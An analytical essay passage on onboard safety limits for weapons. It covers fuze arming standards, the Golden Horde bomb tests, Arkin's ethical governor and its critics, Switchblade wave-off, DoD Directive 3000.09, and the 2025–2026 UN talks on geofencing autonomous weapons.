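SORA does not apply to armed drones, but weapons had onboard safety devices long before drones had geofences. The most widespread one is in the fuze, which sets off the warhead. The fuze keeps the warhead from exploding until the munition arms, even if someone drops the munition or a stray electrical signal reaches it. After that, the fuze can set off the warhead, for example on impact.

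### What has to happen before a munition arms

American fuze designers work to the military standard MIL-STD-1316, whose current edition is the US Department of Defense's *Fuze Design, Safety Criteria for* (2017). According to *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a briefing from the American defence industry association NDIA, most of the safety requirements followed deaths among soldiers and civilians. Fuzes from the First World War and earlier mostly relied on a single safety mechanism, and the warheads were prone to going off by accident. In the Second World War, designers began to require two independent "environments" before a fuze could arm, meaning physical conditions that a normal launch produces, such as strong acceleration.

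Under NDIA guidelines, two fuze safety features are independent only if the failure or subversion of one does not affect the other and they sense different environments. Velocity and acceleration count as the same environment. A computer can calculate velocity from acceleration over time, so one faulty accelerometer could make both readings falsely indicate a launch.

The fuze also may not rely on reports from the weapon's main computer. NDIA's *Fuze Safety Design Quiz* rejects a design in which the guidance processor reports to the fuze that it has measured strong acceleration for several seconds after the launch signal, because the fuze has not sensed the acceleration itself. The launch signal and the unplugging of the cable to the aircraft do not qualify either, because they are events, not environments.

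The fuze must also delay arming to give the munition time to get clear of whoever launched it. NDIA slides on the 2017 edition recommend that a single safety and arming device contain everything that prevents arming before the delay ends. Separate boards in the US armed services review fuze safety, and NATO has a counterpart to the American standard.

Much of this resembles runtime assurance. The guidance computer can be as complex as its designers like, because a small device with its own sensors controls whether the warhead can arm. Like Safeguard, the fuze starts in the safe state. Its job is easier than a geofence's, though, because it only has to prevent arming until the right conditions occur, whereas a geofence has to act at the right moment in flight.

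The fuze protects the people who store, carry and launch the munition by checking only that a normal launch and separation have taken place. A bomb that a pilot releases correctly over the wrong town meets those conditions and will arm.

### Golden Horde: bombs with preset rules

Golden Horde was a US Air Force research programme on bombs that share information after release and divide up targets among themselves. Engineers fitted the Small Diameter Bomb with a radio, a processor and a seeker that homes in on GPS jammers. Before the flight, a mission planner loaded the rules of engagement, a set of constraints on the bombs' behaviour. The bombs could also use only "plays" from an approved list. A play is a set behaviour, such as striking several targets at the same moment, that the group can switch on or off when preset conditions hold.

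The Air Force Research Laboratory, or AFRL, published an account of each of the three flight tests.

| Date | Bombs | What AFRL reported |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2020 | 2 | The bombs picked the two highest-priority targets but hit a fallback location |
| 19 February 2021 | 4 | The bombs found a target that appeared during the test, followed the rules and hit several targets at coordinated times |
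| 25 May 2021 | 6 | The bombs received a new target from a ground station, and two of them struck one target together |

In the first test, an F-16 released two bombs, which made radio contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Their software checked the preloaded rules, found that the jammer was not the highest-priority target, and identified the two targets that were. But an improper software load kept the resulting guidance commands from reaching the navigation system. Without the new coordinates, the bombs flew to what AFRL calls a "fail-safe target location".

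The safe fallback was therefore another impact point. AFRL does not describe the bombs turning away, disarming or destroying themselves. It also does not give the point's location or say who chose it, but presumably a planner had entered a spot on the test range where an impact would do no harm.

A falling bomb cannot hover or fly home, so the best a planner can do is choose somewhere harmless for it to land. Safeguard relies on the same idea when it cuts a drone's power over an empty field. A harmless spot is easy to find on a test range, but in a war it would have to still be empty when the bomb arrives, which may be hours after the planner picked it.

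The software and the steering both worked, but the choice the software made after applying the rules did not reach the steering. This did no damage because the bombs already had a harmless destination. If they had started with a real target that the rules then excluded, the same fault would have left them flying towards it. An onboard rule works only if its decision reaches the steering or the warhead, which is why Safeguard has its own line to the motor power.

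Breaking Defense reported that the bombs missed their targets in the first test. Scott, in *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration*, called the test a partial success, and the AFRL officer in charge of munitions called it successful. The second test partly supports the officer's optimism. AFRL (2021) reported that the team had fixed the software, checked it in simulations that included the real hardware, and flown four bombs without a repeat of the fault.

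It is harder to judge how well the rules constrained the bombs. The only rule that AFRL describes in action ranked targets by priority, which determines what the bombs hit first but not whether they may strike at all. AFRL does not describe a test in which the rules forbade a target that the bombs would otherwise have attacked. It also does not mention a separate monitor for the bombs' choices, so the rules probably ran in the same software that picked the targets, much as DJI's fence ran inside the autopilot.

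There were also few tests. Even if we count all 12 bombs as independent trials with no broken rules, the result would be compatible with a violation rate of about one in five. Deliberate attempts to break the rules, like those on the X-62A, would have been a stronger test.

The third test added a way to communicate with the bombs after release, which a ground station used to direct them to a new high-priority target (AFRL, 2021). The same link could presumably carry an order to stop, but AFRL reported using it only to change the target. A wrong message could also redirect the bombs, just as one could change ICAROUS's boundaries.

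AFRL calls these weapons semi-autonomous because they follow preset rules and use only approved plays, but it also writes that the technology lets them respond to changes "without real-time human intervention". A bomb that chooses among targets after release, with nobody confirming the choice, seems to fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. People set its rules in advance, but people also set a geofence's rules in advance, and that doesn't put a pilot at the controls.

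The Air Force cancelled the planned tests with a decoy missile and moved the programme to Colosseum, a simulation environment for testing cooperative weapons. It had no plans to put the technology on the Small Diameter Bomb itself.

### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues built a prototype of an "ethical governor", a component that would check every attack an armed robot proposed. They named it after the mechanical governor that keeps a steam engine within its speed limits. It sits between the software that decides to attack and the hardware that would carry out the decision. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which opposes fully autonomous weapons, treats it as the main proposal for making such weapons obey the law.

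The governor holds a list of constraints in logical form, each with a label that shows whether it is a prohibition or an obligation. Prohibitions come from the laws of war or from the rules of engagement for a mission. Obligations come from the mission's orders, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. Constraints from the laws of war stay in long-term storage, and changing them takes two people's permission. The governor then checks each proposed attack in five steps:

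1. The robot's perception system classifies the target and gives a certainty for the classification. If the certainty is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot may not attack, though it may move to get a better view.
2. A program turns the sensor and mission data into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
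3. The governor tests every active prohibition. If any of them applies, it blocks the attack.
4. It looks for an obligation that requires the attack. If there is none, it blocks the attack.
5. It searches through the available weapons and release positions for a combination that keeps the expected harm to civilians and buildings within a limit.

Let $\lambda$ be the certainty, $\tau$ the threshold, $C_F$ the prohibitions and $C_O$ the obligations. Let $D$ be the expected collateral damage and $n$ the military importance of the target. The governor permits the attack only if all four of these conditions hold:

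$$\lambda \ge \tau, \qquad \text{no } c \in C_F \text{ applies}, \qquad \text{some } c \in C_O \text{ applies}, \qquad D \le D_{\max}(n)$$

Like a fuze, the governor keeps the weapon safe by default. It is stricter than the law requires because it blocks even lawful attacks that nobody has ordered. When it blocks an attack, the robot resumes its mission and the operator receives an explanation.

The damage limit depends on a table that the researchers filled with hypothetical values:

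| Military importance of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (low) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (high) | High |

At level 5, every amount of damage in the table is acceptable, so only the prohibitions can stop the attack. The person who grades the target therefore decides how much the fifth step can limit the attack.

### Two simulated attacks

Tests of the prototype governor used a simulated drone armed with missiles and guided bombs. The drone's main software was set to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to evaluate. The map had two kill zones, and one rule prohibited attacks outside the mission boundaries. This rule is a geofence for weapon release that applies to the position of the target, not the aircraft.

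In the first scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The main software proposes an attack, but the governor blocks it because it prohibits attacks near cultural landmarks, and the cemetery counts as one.

In the second, harder scenario, an enemy convoy is near a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy, and an order requires the drone to attack convoys. The governor starts with the most effective weapon, a 500-pound guided bomb, and tries different release positions. It rejects those that would damage the hospital or the apartment building, then finds a position that spares both buildings but would probably kill the people in the taxi. The target has an importance of 2, which allows low collateral damage, so the governor permits the attack.

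This outcome depends on the order of the search. As described, the governor tries a less effective weapon only if the first one fails the checks. The bomb passed, so the governor never compared it with a missile that might have spared the taxi. In the researchers' invented figures, the missile had a much smaller danger area but only a 20 per cent chance of destroying the convoy, against 90 per cent for the bomb. A commander might still choose the bomb, but it was not the least harmful option available.

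In the cemetery case, someone had marked the cemetery on the map as a landmark, and the governor's rule kept attacks away from it, as a stay-out region would. The governor did not detect the funeral or assess who else might be there. If the cemetery had not been marked, the soldiers would have been legitimate targets inside a kill zone. NASA's geofences depend on the operator's polygon in the same way. In both scenarios the enemy was already inside a kill zone, so the rule about mission boundaries never had to block an attack.

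### The governor cannot check what the robot sees

All of these checks depend on the perception system, which classifies a group of people as soldiers or not and estimates how certain that classification is. The Georgia Tech researchers stated that they assumed accurate target identification would become possible.

Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics, makes this the centre of his criticism in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012). He calls the governor a "back-end system" that relies entirely on information from other systems, which nobody has built yet. He also says it has no inference engine, which is not quite right, because the prototype used a logic interpreter to apply its rules. But an interpreter can only reason from the statements it receives. If the perception system labels a wedding party as soldiers, the governor will apply the laws of war as though they were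 soldiers.

The certainty threshold offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose 10,000 people live in an area and 100 of them are fighters. The perception system recognises 95 per cent of the fighters and mistakes 5 per cent of the civilians for fighters. It will flag 95 fighters and 495 civilians, so about five in six of those flagged are civilians. If it reports a certainty of 95 per cent each time, all of them will pass a threshold of 90 per cent. The governor would catch the problem only if the reported certainty were accurate, which it cannot check.

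In the terms of ASTM F3269, the governor is a safety monitor that takes its most important data from the complex function. The Georgia Tech design includes a second source, a military network that would supply outside intelligence about the target. This could catch some errors, as Safeguard's comparison of two position sources does, but the researchers had not yet decided how to combine the governor's two sources.

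Sharkey's second objection concerns proportionality, the rule that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. He says the easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim that do the least damage, for which the US military already had software. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. His example is a target near a school with 200 children, where better software might mean that only 50 of them die. The governor's search deals with the easy problem, but people wrote its answer to the hard one in the table before the mission.

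He also objects to the word "ethical". If a court forces the owner of a care home to install a thermostat that keeps the rooms warm, that does not make the thermostat ethical, because the people who had it installed made the moral decision. Arkin's comparison with a steam engine tends to support this. The governor is more modest and easier to evaluate when seen as a regulator that people set.

Human Rights Watch argues that better sensors would not be enough. In its example, a frightened mother runs after her two children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could understand the scene, while a robot might detect one person running towards it and two armed people.

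### Arkin's reply

Arkin largely concedes the point about perception. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remain. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he calls the governor "baby-steps" and does not claim to have a solution that an army could use. He supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, but not a ban, which he thinks would end the research before anyone learns whether it can save civilians.

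Arkin also argues that robots should be compared with human soldiers, not with perfection. A US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006 found that about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, and that fewer than half would report a colleague for unethical behaviour. He argues that a robot can hold its fire when the target is uncertain because it has no anger and does not need to protect itself.

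The survey is good evidence that soldiers break the rules, but it does not measure how often they mistake a civilian for a fighter. A governor might well prevent revenge killings, since a robot has no wish for revenge. But holding fire in doubtful cases helps prevent killings from misidentification only if the robot's certainty figure is accurate.

Arkin also argues that robots should work only in narrow settings. In his counterpoint to *The Case For Banning Killer Robots* (2015), he suggests clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. He would use armed robots in high-intensity wars between states, where they are less likely to meet civilians, and only alongside soldiers who can override them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, agrees that narrow settings may make it much easier to tell legitimate targets from others. But he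 does not accept that doing better than human soldiers is enough, because he thinks that standard depends on a controversial view of ethics that judges actions mainly by their results.

The argument for narrow settings is the strongest part of Arkin's reply, but in those settings most of the protection for civilians doesn't come from the governor. If the only people in an area are combatants, even a poor perception system will make few fatal mistakes about civilians. The boundary protects civilians, along with whoever makes sure that none are inside it. NASA's crop-sprayer study relied on a cleared field in the same way.

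Each of the governor's constraints has a switch that marks it as active or inactive, which lets commanders choose the rules for a mission but also lets an operator override a rule. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) designed a companion program called a responsibility advisor and examined the implications of such overrides. Recording who switched off a rule would help establish blame but would not stop the attack.

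In a paper for the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017), Arkin judged that battlefield use was probably "a decade or two away". By then his group had adapted the governor for a small robot that would step in when relations between Parkinson's patients and their caregivers deteriorated. The same paper describes a project at the US Naval Postgraduate School that is closer to a geofence. Researchers there gave an unmanned undersea vehicle a set of constraints and tested whether it could complete a search without entering off-limits regions. This rule is much easier to enforce than one about combatants because it depends only on the vehicle's position.

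### Calling off a loitering munition

A loitering munition is an expendable aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until its operator or its software picks a target. The best documented onboard limit on these weapons is a function for calling off the attack. The American company AeroVironment builds it into its Switchblade munitions, which the US Army first used in 2012 and the United States has supplied to Ukraine.

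AeroVironment calls the ability to abort an attack "wave-off". An operator who sees noncombatants near the target can abort at any time and then attack the same target or a different one, according to ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020). Popular Science's *Everything to know about Switchblades, the attack drones the US gave Ukraine* also reports that the operator can call off a strike if the situation changes. The company still listed the feature for its current models in ASDNews' *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munition* (2025).

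When an operator waves off a munition with a motor, it can climb away and circle again, so unlike the Golden Horde bombs, it does not need a crash site as a fallback. In F3269's terms, the operator is the safety monitor and the climb is the recovery function. The operator also supplies the judgement that Human Rights Watch says machines lack, if the camera shows enough and there is enough time.

An operator may have little time to wave off a strike. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600 Block 2* gives a sprint speed of 115 mph (about 51 metres per second). If the operator takes one second to react and the signal takes another half second to arrive, the munition travels about 77 metres before it begins to turn away. An operator who notices a civilian when the munition is closer than that cannot stop the strike. No public figures show how often operators have used wave-off or how often it came too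 late.

A documented geographic limit is much harder to find. Military policy addresses the area and duration of an attack, but a policy is not a device that enforces them. The munition's endurance sets an outer limit. The Block 2 can fly for more than 50 minutes and has a range of more than 110 kilometres. A circle with that radius covers about 38,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of Switzerland, so battery life alone does little to protect people.

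Some munitions limit the type of target instead. Sharkey describes the Israeli Harpy, which searches for radar signals, checks each one against a database of friendly radars and dives at any that is not listed. The check works without an operator, but the Harpy cannot tell whether a radar belongs to an anti-aircraft battery or stands on the roof of a school. A map of protected sites could help protect the school if the school were marked on it and the munition's position were accurate.

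Newer Switchblades also have software that recognises people, vehicles and ships. It sorts objects by type, so civilians and soldiers both count as people. AeroVironment advertises that the software works even where GPS is unavailable and communications are poor. In those conditions, an operator's wave-off command may not get through, and a geofence that relies on satellites would lose its position. Whether the munition then breaks off or completes its attack depends on a setting chosen before launch.

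## Military and diplomatic rules on where and for how long an autonomous weapon may act

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The 2023 edition requires the department to test its autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to make sure that they complete engagements within the timeframe and geographic area that the commander and operator intended, and within any other limits on the operation. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 edition mentioned only the timeframe.

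### How close the directive comes to runtime assurance

This clause closely resembles a runtime assurance requirement. It sets limits and allows the weapon two responses when it cannot stay within them, regardless of how its main software chose the target.

| Part of a system under ASTM F3269 | Counterpart in Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|
| Predefined bounds | The time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended |
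| Safety monitor | None named, though something has to detect that the weapon cannot stay within the limits |
| Trigger threshold | None |
| Recovery function | Ending the engagement or asking an operator |
| Level of assurance | Rigorous, realistic testing, with no failure rate |

The missing threshold matters because the weapon has to look ahead. Suppose a commander allows a loitering munition 20 minutes, and with 90 seconds left it finds a target 5 kilometres away. At 51 metres per second it needs 98 seconds to get there, so it would strike 8 seconds late. If $t$ is the present time, $d$ the distance to the target, $v$ the munition's speed and $T$ the end of the permitted period, the attack may go ahead only if

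$$t + \frac{d}{v} \le T$$

The weapon has to check this while it can still turn away. The area limit needs a similar prediction, because a truck driving at 20 metres per second covers almost 2 kilometres in those 98 seconds and could be inside the permitted area when the munition finds it but outside when the munition arrives. Asking an operator is an option only if the radio link works, so a jammed munition would have to break off the attack.

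The directive leaves all of this to the designers. It does not require the check to run separately from the software that picks the targets, so a manufacturer could put both in the same program if the weapon passed its tests. Civil rules are more specific. Even Europe's lowest containment level limits how often a drone may leave its operational volume or which failures may cause it to. The Defense Department's own fuze standard calls for independent safety features.

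Under the directive, senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before they are fielded. The officials could insist on an independent monitor, but the directive does not require one. The deputy secretary can waive their review when the military need is urgent. The directive is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without asking anyone outside the government.

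### The Red Cross's limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2022), which promotes the laws of war, wants states to limit where, for how long and at what scale an autonomous weapon may be used. It also wants them to limit the types of target, for instance to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and to keep the weapons away from places where civilians are present. People would have to supervise each weapon and be able to deactivate it in time. These limits would apply to weapons that remain legal under the bans ICRC (2026) also calls for, which cover autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects no one can foresee.

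Limits on time and area are meant partly to let a person exercise judgement about a specific attack. A commander weighs the likely harm to civilians using information about one place at one time, and that information goes out of date. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to carrying civilians. A geofence would not protect a bus that stayed inside the area. A short time limit would reduce the risk, and a rule that allowed attacks only on objects that are military by nature would rule out targeting the bus at all.

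The ICRC does not specify how many hours an autonomous weapon may operate or how many square kilometres it may cover. This is reasonable, since a sensible limit at sea would be far too wide in a city, but it leaves the people planning the attack to decide the size of the area.

In an older statement, the ICRC said the problem lies in the selection and attack of targets, and that autonomy in movement or navigation is irrelevant to the debate. An armed drone could stay inside its stay-in region and still fire a missile at a target several kilometres outside it. A geofence meant to limit the use of force therefore has to apply to the position of the target as well as the aircraft, as the mission-boundary rule in Arkin's governor did.

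### The United Nations draft

States have mainly discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so in practice a single state can block a decision. According to United Nations (2025), the parties instructed a group of government experts in 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty.

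The experts worked on a draft that their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) (the initials stand for the expert group and its subject), contains something close to a geofence rule. Under it, states should

- limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake on its own;
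- keep the weapon's operation to "a defined perimeter";
- make sure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

Several of these measures resemble features of NASA's Safeguard, which keeps its boundaries fixed from take-off and can end the flight without help from the autopilot. But the draft uses "should", which marks a recommendation in diplomatic texts, as it does in ASTM's standards. It also does not limit the size of the perimeter. A circle with a radius of 110 kilometres, the range of a Switchblade 600, would count as a defined perimeter, although it would do little to reduce harm to civilians, which is the rule's stated aim. The draft's prohibitions are worded more firmly, and one of them covers weapons whose effects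 in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires.

By July 2026 the text had lost its restriction to objects that are military by nature, and the ICRC asked for the restriction to be restored. After more changes, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. A United Nations transcript shows that Türkiye's delegate was still commenting on a paragraph about mission parameters that day. When the parties met the following week to prepare their review conference, France's delegate listed limits on a weapon's ability to change those parameters among the missing elements. The machine transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

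Panama regretted that the report had lost the December draft's practical guidance on applying human judgement and control, which had included the limits on area and duration. But in den Bosch called the result monumental and pointed out that the report still specified how people exercise control. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the group's progress but was a good enough basis for negotiations.

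The September report, as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as a result, without intervention by a human operator. In den Bosch stated for the record that the system's capability matters, not the purpose its designers built it for. He also distinguished a group of targets picked by people, such as a particular enemy formation, from a category within which the weapon selects its own targets.

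A weapon confined by a geofence can still meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. A munition programmed to attack any tank inside a polygon selects its own targets, even though people chose the polygon and the type of target.

### The November 2026 review conference

The parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty, gives the most detailed account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He reports that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Over the week, the "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on the last night, the draft proposed to negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to including prohibitions and restrictions.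 By half past three, the draft had dropped the prohibitions and restrictions and replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate".

The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but left its content and legal status undecided. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. As of December 2026, the UN process has produced no binding limit on where or for how long an autonomous weapon may act.

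### Arguments for and against binding limits

Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, counts 130 countries, a majority of states, in favour of a binding instrument and over 70 that were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. The second group numbered 42 in September 2025, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The delegates' speeches in September 2026 show that some positions were far apart.

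| State | What it wanted next | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Negotiations on a protocol | Differing national interpretations could undermine international law, and the technology is moving quickly |
| Switzerland | A binding instrument, possibly with non-binding parts | The agreed text is a workable basis, and further discussion alone would not match the urgency |
| India | More structured discussion | States face different security situations, and rules should not hold back legitimate research |
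| United States | A multi-year mandate with more meetings | Experts still have to work out how existing law applies and when to review modified weapons |
| Russia | More discussion and no new restrictions | Existing law already applies in full, and autonomous weapons can reduce harm |

Russia is right that existing law applies, and the experts' draft affirms it, but a submission by the ICRC points out that states disagree about which limits follow from that law. One government may conclude that a munition must not search for more than an hour while another accepts a whole day, and both can believe they are complying. ICRC (2026) also argues that clear rules would save developers from costly redesigns.

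The American request for more technical work has some merit, since "a defined perimeter" is too vague for an engineer to build to. But negotiators could do that work while drafting a treaty, and Austria argued that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining issues. The United States already expects its own weapons to stay within a commander's limits on time and area, so it can hardly object that such limits are impractical. A treaty would extend them to other countries and prevent any government that stayed in it from dropping them on its own.

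Even a binding limit would be hard for outsiders to check. A munition with a geofence looks the same as one without, because the difference is in the software. An observer who sees a strike in the wrong place cannot tell whether the boundary failed, somebody switched it off or it never existed. The December draft does not provide for inspections and leaves each state to investigate its own incidents, so enforcement would depend largely on how carefully states examine their own weapons.

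### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, already requires the states that are party to it to review new weapons. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out its own reviews and does not have to publish them. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Türkiye, which is also not a party and opposes a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, has stated on record that it would conduct reviews only in accordance with its own obligations.

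Reviewers consider the weapon's design and expected use, including whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects. For a rifle, the answers are much the same everywhere. A munition that finds its own targets might make few mistakes in a desert and many in a suburb, so reviewers might approve it only for areas without civilians. An onboard boundary enforces the geographical part of that condition, which would otherwise be only an instruction in a manual.

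Suppose, for illustration, that a munition's software misidentifies 5 per cent of civilians as fighters, and that its permitted area contains 20 civilians while a nearby town has 9,900. The software would wrongly flag one person on average if the munition stayed inside the area, and 495 if it strayed over the town.

| How often the munition strays over the town | Extra civilians wrongly flagged, averaged over all flights |
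|---|---|
| 1 flight in 100 | 5 |
| 1 flight in 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 1 flight in 10,000 | 0.05 |

If the boundary fails once in 100 flights, the town accounts for about five in six of the mistakes, even though the munition rarely flies over it. At one failure in 10,000 flights, about 95 per cent of the mistakes happen inside the permitted area. The reviewers would therefore need to know how often the boundary fails. Useful evidence would include tests with jammed and falsified satellite signals, an analysis of faults that could disable both the boundary and the targeting software at once, and a record of who can move the boundary or turn it off. The reviewers would also need to know what the munition does when it reaches the boundary, since flying into the ground may be harmless in a desert but deadly beside a road.

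A government can get this evidence most easily before it buys the weapon. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, in a note on UNODA's page for the 2026 talks, describes procurement as the phase in which states specify how people will interact with a weapon and conduct legal reviews and assurance. A defence ministry could write F3269's requirements into the contract and give the resulting evidence to its lawyers.

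It is less clear how much of the surrounding equipment a review should cover. The September definition refers to components "operating together", and EJIL: Talk! warns that, read literally, this could extend Article 36 to sensors and computers that only feed information to a weapon. The wider reading has some merit for a geofence, because a geofence that works perfectly can still enforce the wrong boundary if a planning computer sends the munition the wrong polygon.

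Under the December draft, states should review any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. France listed reviews of modified weapons among the elements missing from the September report. Enforcing the boundary on separate hardware would make software updates easier to review, much as F3269 is meant to ease upgrades to civil aircraft, but reviewers would still have to examine how the new software behaves inside the boundary.

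A legal review also cannot approve the particular boundary a commander will draw months or years later. Before each attack, the commander still has to find out who is inside the boundary and cancel the attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. An attack within the same boundary may be lawful in the morning and unlawful by the afternoon, and the munition will enforce the boundary equally reliably in either case.

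## Which parts of the civil design carry over to weapons

The effect of a geofence on an armed drone depends on what the enforcement device controls. A flight limit restricts where the vehicle may go, a release limit restricts where its weapon may arm or leave the aircraft, and a strike limit restricts what the weapon may hit. Safeguard enforces only a flight limit. Flying and striking are harder to separate in a loitering munition, because the vehicle is the weapon.

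The table compares two systems that limit where an aircraft may go with two that restrain weapons.

| | Safeguard | Auto GCAS | Bomb fuze | Arkin's governor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | Edge of a polygon | The ground | Safe separation from the launcher | Laws of war and mission rules |
| Data | Its own position sensors | The jet's position and a terrain map | Launch conditions that the fuze senses itself | The robot's own view of the target |
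| Monitor | Predicts where the drone would fall | Predicts the path of a pull-up | Checks two independent conditions | Checks each proposed attack against rules |
| Recovery | Cuts the power | Rolls upright and pulls up | Stays unarmed | Withholds fire |
| Coverage | Flights over cleared ground with a good position | Flights with a good position and map | From storage until arming | Until the weapon leaves the robot |
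| Cost of a false alarm | A wrecked drone | A few seconds | A dud | A missed target |

Safeguard, Auto GCAS and the fuze all use physical quantities such as position, height and acceleration. The governor depends instead on identifying people, and that identification comes from the software it supervises. A release limit based on position seems the most promising feature to transfer because it would combine the governor's recovery with Safeguard's data.

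The bound needs some adaptation, because ASTM defines predefined bounds as limits set during design, but a commander would draw a weapon's boundary hours or days before an attack. The designer can fix only the rule, such as "do not arm outside the loaded polygon". The polygon becomes input data, which must be assured because F3269 lets a monitor use only assured data.

### The case for transfer

A position check does not have to recognise anything. Suppose its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The chance that a munition 12 metres outside its boundary is measured as inside is then about one in a billion. Real satellite positioning errors fit this model less well, but software that identifies targets is much less reliable. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data from 2024 showed that Maven, the US military's targeting system, identified objects correctly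 about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Newer versions may do better, but they would have to improve enormously to match a position check.

Recovery is also simpler because the safe action before release is to do nothing, which needs no working autopilot, spare battery or empty field. An engineer can put a relay in the release circuit that stays open until the monitor closes it, so a failed monitor leaves the weapon on the aircraft. F3269 requires a recovery output to be ready whenever the monitor selects it, and withholding fire nearly always is. Hobbs and colleagues describe safety filters that keep the command as close as possible to the main controller's, but a monitor can only allow or block a weapon release.

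Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, makes the most direct argument for carrying the civil design over to weapons in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). He points to the war in Ukraine, where jamming cuts the link between drones and their operators, and operators with a working link have too many targets to review properly. He argues that human approval of every attack can no longer be the main safeguard, so responsibility should attach to decisions that commanders still have time to make.

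In Carey's scheme, a commander divides the battlefield into cells and gives each one a risk class, a time window and a ceiling on autonomy. Each weapon carries a certified rating for the kinds of target it can engage. Consider a munition that crosses three cells on one flight:

1. In a cell that the commander has classified as free of civilians and friendly troops, it may attack a permitted class of target by itself.
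2. In a cell with a hospital, only a weapon with a higher rating may choose targets. This munition does not have one, so it needs a person's approval.
3. When the time window for a cell expires, it drops to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new designation.

The munition changes modes using a clock and a map that the crew loaded before launch, so an opponent cannot prevent the change by cutting the radio link. Militaries already use "kill boxes", map cells where commanders turn permission to fire on and off at set times. Carey's proposal adds levels of autonomy to this system, which military staffs know how to run.

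The idea is older than his article. Richard Moyes, of the British campaign group Article 36, wanted to limit autonomous weapons in time and space so that people could anticipate their effects. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law lists geofencing and limits on size, weight and power as possible ways to do this. People who disagree about banning these weapons can still agree to limit where they operate. Wood (2025), for example, rejects a blanket ban in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* but accepts that the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants restricts when and where autonomous weapons may operate.

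*An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* argues that US policy already contains the limits and constraints people call for. The policy does contain them, but Directive 3000.09 does not require an independent device to enforce a commander's limits. A civil design carried over to weapons would provide that device.

### What happens after release

Doing nothing is no longer a safe default once the weapon has left the aircraft. If a drone flying at 40 metres per second drops an unguided bomb from 3,000 metres, the bomb falls for about 25 seconds and lands almost a kilometre ahead of the release point, ignoring air resistance. A release limit must therefore check the predicted impact point, because a limit that checks only the drone's position could allow a bomb to land outside the polygon.

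Even a correct prediction gives only the place where the bomb will land. In the 25 seconds the bomb takes to fall, a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers about 370 metres, so it could drive into the impact area from well outside it. An unguided bomb cannot change course in response. In F3269's terms, it is outside the system's coverage because no recovery function works after release.

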